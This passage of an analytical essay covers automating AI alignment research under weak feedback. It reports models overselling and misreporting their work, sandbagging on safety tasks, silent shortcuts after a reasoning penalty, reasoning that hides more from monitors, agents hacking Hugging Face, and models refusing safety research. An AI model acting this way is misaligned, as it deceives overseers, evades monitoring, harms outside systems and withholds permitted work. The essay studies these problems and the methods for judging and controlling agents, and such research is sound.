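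Greenblatt also asked separate copies of the model to review the work. This helped in straightforward cases, but misleading write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewers too, occasionally even when he had told them which kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated could look better than honest runs that had achieved more, so the reviewers' ratings were sometimes a surprisingly poor guide to real progress. A company that trained on such ratings would be using the kind of biased grader described in section two.

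He suspects the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. He doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging his projects, and compares their behaviour to motivated reasoning, which would still degrade their work out of habit.

An experienced user can notice behaviour that nobody has thought to test for, and can describe it in more detail than a benchmark score gives. But Greenblatt didn't count how often the behaviour occurred or compare tasks that differed only in how easily he could check them. His hard-to-check projects were often also long and difficult, so some of the failures may have come from the difficulty. He acknowledges that he pushes models closer to their limits than most people do, and that he often can't tell a lack of honesty from a lack of ability. Some people told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed less of the behaviour.

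His account also includes only the problems he discovered. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, we should trust his impressions most on projects where he later learned what the model had really done. If a model misled him and he never found out, he would remember the project as a success.

Other people who work with these models see them more favourably. In the LessWrong comments on the essay, an AI lab employee who sometimes calls current AIs "pretty aligned" objected to its overall tone but not to any particular claim. The disagreement seems to be less about what the models do than about how much it matters.

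In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks as hard to check as his own. He thought it was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing one. GPT-6 Astra's results fit the first prediction. The second is harder to test because testers can't agree on what an honest and complete report would contain for those tasks.

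### Fewer admissions, more silent shortcuts

In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a measure of honesty became misleading. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do. Shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

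A model penalised for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning can avoid the penalty by not taking them or by not writing about them, and training reinforces either response. Counting only the shortcuts discussed in the reasoning would have shown a large improvement, even though the remaining shortcuts had become harder to find. Google cites this case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

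The same thing could happen with research reports if graders mark an agent down whenever it mentions a failed experiment. Fewer reported failures would then be weak evidence of better research.

The case also limits what we can conclude from GPT-6 Astra's low rate of flags. OpenAI's monitor judged the replayed coding tasks by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI also reports in the card that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things there. Some of the fall from 19.5% to 13.6% could therefore reflect less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning during training, so the cause may differ from that in Google's run. Less revealing reasoning can't easily explain the fall in falsified labels, because a tester can identify a false label without reading the model's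 reasoning.

### Reports that nobody can check

The evidence from checkable work includes many encouraging results. Anthropic reports low rates of deception for Opus 4.7, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. That model refused to help with 33% of simulated safety research tasks, down from 88% for Opus 4.6. A refusal delays the research but doesn't mislead anyone about whether the work is done. The agents in Anthropic's study of ten faults did useful research, and the monitor rarely flagged them for cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute found no unprompted sabotage when it gave GPT-6 Astra safety research tasks in a simulated AI company.

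In all of these cases, testers had some way to recognise bad behaviour, but often the work doesn't provide one. OpenAI points out that if a model deliberately did poor safety research, its actions alone might not show whether it was unwilling or unable to do better. This is one reason developers read models' reasoning, and why it is worrying when the reasoning reveals less.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 research reports from its agents and can check 800 of them. It finds 40 of these, or 5%, are misleading. The other 200 might all be honest or all be misleading, so the overall share of misleading reports could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. Greenblatt's experience suggests the rate is higher where checking is hard, so assuming 5% for the unchecked reports would probably be too low.

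Now suppose the company uses its 800 checks to train the agents, and their rate of misleading reports on checkable work falls from 5% to 1%. The rate across all reports could then be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%. The top of the range has hardly moved, because it depends mostly on the 200 reports that the company can't check. Experts could narrow the range by spending weeks investigating a sample of those reports, but only if that were enough to tell whether a report was misleading.

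## What plans to automate alignment research do about weak feedback

In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, argued that existing alignment methods depend on human supervision, and that people could not supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team has since collapsed, according to Transformer, but companies still pursue its goal. Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic, where he hopes to build a model as good as people at alignment research. OpenAI wants an automated researcher that would make AI more capable as well as better aligned.

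### What the companies say now

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a full automated AI researcher, which could also do alignment research, by March 2028. By mid-August, its agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of its research staff. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue.

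OpenAI also reports that its agents succeed more often than they did in January, but it could calculate success rates only for tasks whose outcome it could establish. The rates therefore cover the part of research where outcome feedback works best, and the agents could be improving at that part without getting better at the rest.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes a plan to work through the alignment problem with the automated researcher over many rounds, building up safety cases for more capable systems. He also acknowledges that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than skills that are hard to quantify. This complicates his plan, because skill at judging safety cases is hard to quantify.

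Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that automating alignment research becomes increasingly important for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company considers it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including teams that develop AI. The roadmap sets dated targets for security, safeguards and policy, but none for automating alignment research.

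In October, Anthropic also retired its existing alignment goal while it considers which goals would be most effective. As part of that goal, it had checked a sample of its training data and rewards against Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. Anthropic can't tell from this result whether the rewards were sound or the check missed the same problems as the reviews.

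In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind emphasize aligning the models that may soon do AI research. They think today's models are probably similar enough to those future ones that progress on aligning today's models has a good chance of carrying over. Shallow Review's outside overview, *Google Deepmind*, also lists automated alignment research among the safety team's activities.

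### Three kinds of alignment work

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes three things that "automating alignment research" can mean. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once somebody has decided what to aim for. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making a particular model more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

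Cotton-Barratt classifies benchmark design as conceptual research, although researchers usually do it as part of their experiments. He expects AI to take over the rest of empirical research without much special effort, because it requires nearly the same skills as capability research. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it lacks a verifiable sign of progress.

The table lists six ways of coping with weak feedback, and the kind of work that each suits best.

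| Response | Where the score comes from | How soon it arrives | Degraded work that could still pass | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automate only work with a measurable result | Benchmarks chosen by people | Hours | Flaws the benchmarks leave out, and withheld ideas | Empirical, direct |
| Use checkable work to improve the judging of other work | Test problems with known answers | Days or weeks | Flaws unlike those in the test problems | Empirical, then conceptual |
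| Reward the steps | A judge's opinion of each step | Minutes or hours | Steps that only look sensible, and missing steps | All three |
| Train on checkable tasks and rely on generalisation | Scores on the checkable tasks | Hours | Any flaw, if good work doesn't carry over | Conceptual |
| Help people judge (scalable oversight) | Judgements of smaller parts, or of a debate | Hours or days | Flaws in how the parts fit together | Conceptual, direct |
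| Predict results that already exist | Finished research | At once | Mistakes the field hasn't discovered | Empirical, some conceptual |

### People choose the measures and agents raise the scores

The simplest response is to give agents only tasks that can be graded by their outcomes. frmsaul thinks companies could delegate such tasks even to AIs they don't fully trust, since anyone can measure how well a task went. People would then have more time to build threat models, design new metrics and interpret surprising results.

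*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes agents that reduced ten faults in small models. The system froze each agent's account of its method before anyone saw the score, so the agent couldn't invent an explanation for a lucky result.

A score of this kind arrives within hours, but it covers only what the benchmarks measure, and researchers can't tell from the score alone whether an agent has held something back. According to frmsaul, OpenAI has already caught GPT-6 Astra sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) on safety research tasks. Comparing the score with the model's other results and with its predecessor's can help expose sandbagging (see section four).

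This response suits work on known faults, where people have already decided what to fix, but it does much less for the field as a whole. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, agents take over the empirical work and leave people with the conceptual work of choosing the measures, which has the slowest feedback. He concludes that abundant automated experiments make it more urgent to specify better measures for agents to aim at.

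### Making more of the work checkable

Carlsmith would automate empirical research first, then use a great deal of it to improve how people judge conceptual research. Some of his proposed experiments rely on answers that researchers already have. They could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other specialties can use the AI to reproduce them. They could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people find them. They could also simulate a small civilisation, ask AIs to forecast its future, and run the simulation to check the forecasts.

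These experiments give outcome feedback on the method of judging, which researchers can test many times before they rely on it. Suppose people find 60% of 200 planted errors with one kind of assistance and 75% of another 200 with a second kind. The difference is more than three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance, and the comparison might take a week or two. The research itself can't be tested this way, because nobody has the answers to check it against.

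Planting errors tests reviewers only on the kinds of error people already know how to make. The adversarial defences described in section six had a similar problem, because their inventors tested them only against attacks they had thought of. Reviewers who catch 95% of planted errors might still catch very few of the errors that agents make on their own.

*Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a short post about a research proposal, suggests giving safety researchers AI outputs, some of them faulty, without saying which. If the researchers miss fairly simple flaws, the post argues, nobody should expect them to find complicated ones. A low catch rate would therefore be easier to interpret than a high one. The post's author now thinks the proposal mostly doesn't work as written, though something similar might.

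Carlsmith acknowledges that known answers are scarcest in the fields that most resemble conceptual alignment research. He suggests starting with narrower questions. Philosophers who disagree about free will, for example, often agree on whether a particular objection is strong. He also allows that the experiments may show that even the best ways of assisting people don't help much. A huge team of average crowd workers probably couldn't judge new work in string theory, however cleverly someone divided the task. He thinks the problem is much easier if the AIs being judged are only as good as top human experts and those experts are available to judge them.

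### Rewarding the steps

In 2022, the research organisation Ought argued in *Supervise process, not outcomes* that developers should judge how an AI system reaches its results instead of training it only on the results. This approach is attractive when outcomes arrive late, because a judge can assess an agent's decisions, such as which dataset to use, on the day it makes them.

Shah and Farquhar's team has studied a form of this called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Suppose an agent picks the test set for a lie detector on Monday and reports the detector's accuracy on Friday. In ordinary reinforcement learning, high accuracy on Friday reinforces whatever the agent did on Monday, including choosing easy lies. With MONA, the reward for Monday's choice depends only on a judge's opinion of it, though the judge may consider whether the choice is likely to be useful later.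 Training then doesn't teach the agent to choose easy lies to raise Friday's accuracy, even if the judge wouldn't notice the trick.

This would remove one important cause of degraded work, but it wouldn't make a careless agent careful. If the agent already chooses easy tests out of habit, and the judge thinks they look reasonable, the agent will keep choosing them. The judge also has to notice what is missing. A judge who marks only the steps in the record won't penalise the agent for an experiment it never ran.

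MONA still rewards long plans, but only those whose benefits the judge can recognise and forecast. This is a serious restriction in alignment research, where experienced researchers often disagree about which proposals are promising.

OpenAI has a separate reason to be careful about rewarding steps. Pachocki writes that the company tries not to supervise a model's written reasoning, because a model that gets no reward or penalty for what it writes there has no direct incentive to hide anything. Google's accidental penalty, described in section seven, illustrates the danger. A company could follow this rule by judging only an agent's plans, code and choice of data. But Pachocki says this separation is getting harder to maintain, because models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise much of that tool use and messaging.

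### Relying on generalisation

A company could also train agents on tasks it can check and hope that they do equally good work on tasks it can't. Bowkis and colleagues describe this as pairing a checkable task, the training proxy, with a true task. If the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, the training proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that learned to predict these results well might come to understand what makes models lie, which could help it design a better experiment.

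The main objection to this training is that it can be no better than the tests it uses. Suppose an agent's accuracy at predicting the results of honesty tests rises from 60% to 95%, but all those tests involve models that were prompted to lie. The agent has learned a lot about lying on instruction, but its score would be the same whether or not it could design a test for lies that models tell without being instructed to. The company can't measure that ability directly. If it could, it wouldn't have needed a proxy.

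Supporters of this approach can point out that models already do well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing fairly reliably, so models probably learned it from good feedback on similar tasks. Their success at writing is therefore weak evidence that they will do well at tasks where people's judgement is systematically wrong.

Carlsmith suggests a way to test generalisation. Suppose people can judge physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third. They could train an AI on level one, test it on level two, and treat the result as evidence about level three. This is a sensible experiment that researchers could repeat in many fields. But level-three problems are harder than level-two problems, and people also can't check them. In Greenblatt's experience, models oversold their work most on tasks that were hard to check,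 so a test at level two could miss an increase in overselling at level three.

Researchers could partly solve this with tasks that look uncheckable to the agent but aren't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that experts can judge easily but non-experts can't. The non-experts would supervise the agent, and the experts would check whether the work was good. Each test takes expert time, and the method works only in areas that have reliable experts.

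A theory that predicted how training generalises would remove the need to check the true task. Pachocki says that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of this kind and is unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. The company may therefore need an automated researcher before it can be confident about how to train one. Carlsmith is also concerned that if a model becomes good at fuzzy tasks only after enormous training on measurable ones, it may by then be powerful enough for scheming to be a much greater risk.

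Bowkis and colleagues are less worried about ordinary differences between training and use, because online training on real tasks can reduce them. But this assumes somebody can score the AI's work on those tasks.

### Helping people judge

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided, for example by splitting it into smaller parts or by having two AIs debate it. People could then score the work within hours or days, and the score wouldn't depend on how an experiment turned out.

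Shah and Farquhar's team found that more AI assistance doesn't always improve people's judgement. Evidence gathered by an AI helped people a lot when they were checking the facts in AI-written answers, but if they could also see the AI's reasoning and confidence, they sometimes trusted it too much and became less accurate. Most of the team's recent work on oversight is unpublished experiments on debate.

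Theorists have found a problem with debate called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard ones, so that the opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't locate it. In their solution, prover-estimator debate, the opponent gives a probability for each subclaim instead of picking one to attack. Suppose there are 100 independent subclaims and the opponent gives each a 99% chance of being true. The chance that all are true is only 37% (0.99<sup>100</sup>). The dishonest debater then has to show which of the 100 probabilities is unreasonable, but it can't untangle the argument either.

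The independence assumption matters a great deal. With the same individual probabilities, the chance that all 100 subclaims are true could be as high as 99% if they all depend on the same fact, or zero if no two can be wrong at once. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of scalable oversight have no satisfactory way to handle such connections between subclaims, and an overall safety assessment contains many of them.

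They also point out that some of the smaller parts will still be fuzzy. For example, someone might have to judge how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent. Splitting up the assessment helps only if people judge questions like this one more reliably than they judge the whole. Nobody has yet shown how often that is true in alignment research.

One of their proposals would reduce how much people have to judge. An agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, designed to contain as much of what the field had learned as possible. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and its accuracy would be the first agent's score. This would give a quick, automatic score for a task that looks very fuzzy. If the original research shared a mistake, a faithful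 summary would repeat it and still score well, but people would have a better chance of spotting it in a few studies than in the whole body of research.

### Using results that already exist

Experiments that have already been done can provide feedback without delay because their results are known. A company could train a model to predict those results and then use its forecasts as an early reward for new proposals, correcting the model as real results arrived. Section five described a model that learned to predict benchmark results better than human experts did, though it was less accurate on unpublished ideas.

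Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whole research agents in a similar way. Researchers would take a project that finished after the agent's training data ended, give the agent the project's early notes, meeting records and code, and compare what it did next with what the human team did. The best agents will usually have the fewest test problems, because they tend to be newer and less research has finished since their training data ended. A model whose training data ends in 2023 can be tested on about three years of research, but one whose data ends in mid-2026 can be tested on only a few months of it.

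Anthropic has tried a small version of this on its own staff's work. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Various models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, so the figures don't show that the models have better judgement than its researchers. They do suggest that the models improved, assuming the judge was fair, but nobody carried out the steps the models proposed.

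Finished research can also be wrong. If a test had used the interpretability field's 2023 view of neurons as the correct answer, training on that test would have taught agents to repeat what may have been a mistake.

This approach therefore works best for questions with a stable, repeatable answer, such as which of two training methods makes a model less sycophantic. It can catch an agent that does careless work on such questions. But an agent that makes the same mistakes as the rest of the field would pass, and so would one that does good work on old problems but withholds its best ideas on new ones. No finished research covers models more capable than today's best, so an agent's predictions about such models remain untested until somebody builds one.

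### If capability research moves faster

AI that improves itself might find new ways to align AI, or might become more capable much faster than anyone can align it. Fortune (2026) reports that AI researchers are divided on this, and that many safety experts fear the second outcome. OpenAI says it can't assume that alignment and safety will keep pace.

Some evidence suggests that measurable skills are improving especially quickly. Anthropic measures how much each new Claude model can speed up the training code of a small AI system. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Over part of the same period, models' choices of the next research step improved from 51% to 64%. The two scales can't be compared directly, but speedup can be measured exactly, while somebody has to judge the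 choice of research step.

The effect on the two kinds of research depends on how much of each people still have to do. If people do a share h of the work at their usual speed, and agents do the rest s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose that agents are 50 times as fast as people, and that people still do 5% of capability research and 25% of alignment research. Capability research would then be 14.5 times as fast as before, and alignment research 3.8 times. Doubling the agents' speed would only bring alignment research to 3.9 times, while halving the human share to 12.5% instead would bring it to 7.0 times. These shares are invented, but the calculation shows why better ways of judging research may be worth more than faster agents. It also shows why a company under pressure might be tempted to reduce the human share before it has a good replacement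 for human judgement.

One response to weak feedback is to make alignment research more measurable. This is partly why frmsaul proposes a benchmark for it, since similar ones already exist for capability research. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, but frmsaul expects this effect to be small because so much money and talent already goes into capability research. Cotton-Barratt thinks AI will learn to run alignment experiments anyway, so it is more valuable to work on automating conceptual research, for example by collecting good training examples and building benchmarks for it.

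Pachocki points out that progress on alignment has often come from progress on capabilities. For instance, developers could read a model's reasoning only once models had learned to reason in words. He adds that reading this reasoning is becoming a less reliable tool as models improve, so progress on capabilities can also make alignment harder.

Others think the race matters less because companies can learn from their mistakes. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and still recover. He expects progress to stay smooth and doubts that any single new model will gain a decisive advantage. He left his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work.

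A recent incident gives this view some support. After its agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. The feedback from this harmful action was fast and fairly clear because outsiders could see the damage. If the same agents had written a slightly misleading paper about a safety technique, nothing would have broken, and OpenAI might have had no reason to pause.

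### Whether to wait

Some people conclude that companies should slow down or stop until they can judge the work better. According to Lermen (2026), 20 of the 25 leading AI researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories want the option of slowing development to gain time, and say that competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone.

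In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Coxon told NPR that nobody yet knows whether the control problem will be solved in time if companies keep racing. Within days, the heads of both companies had called for a slower pace, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Pachocki had already written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

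Paul Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, mainly because a company that slowed down after a theft might fall behind the thief. He also isn't confident about alignment. According to *Paul Christiano* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel's introduction to an interview with him, he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AIs will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

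Critics have also objected to the goal of building a human-level alignment researcher, because it gives a company a reason to build human-level AI before it knows how to make it safe. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes stopping just before people hand the research over to AI. The post warns that early successes could make researchers complacent, and that there might be little room for error when something finally went wrong.

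Carlsmith thinks it would be unwise to rely on people alone for alignment research. According to Transformer, about 100 people were working full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI released its first GPT model, and about six times as many were by 2025. If AI speeds up capability research while alignment research depends on a group that small, Carlsmith expects disaster unless alignment turns out to need little work. He also argues that automating alignment research is worth attempting even if it can't solve the whole problem, because AIs doing this research could produce evidence of danger that persuades companies and governments to stop.

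The two sides are closer than they may appear. Carlsmith considers restraint extremely important but doubts the world will manage a long global pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants more time partly so researchers can make better use of existing models. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks an extra year or two could reduce the risk substantially if companies spend it on alignment.

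Two years would allow eight rounds of three-month projects. At 20 projects per round, each agent would receive 160 verdicts, far short of the 855 needed to detect the modest difference in section two. But two years would give people much more time to examine the research directly. If 600 safety researchers each spent a tenth of their time on careful evaluations, and each evaluation took a week, they could complete about 6,000 in that time.

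A slowdown wouldn't by itself lead companies to spend their resources this way. In August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model after finding signs of dangerous hacking ability, and computing power for that class of models fell by 59% in a week. Its researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.
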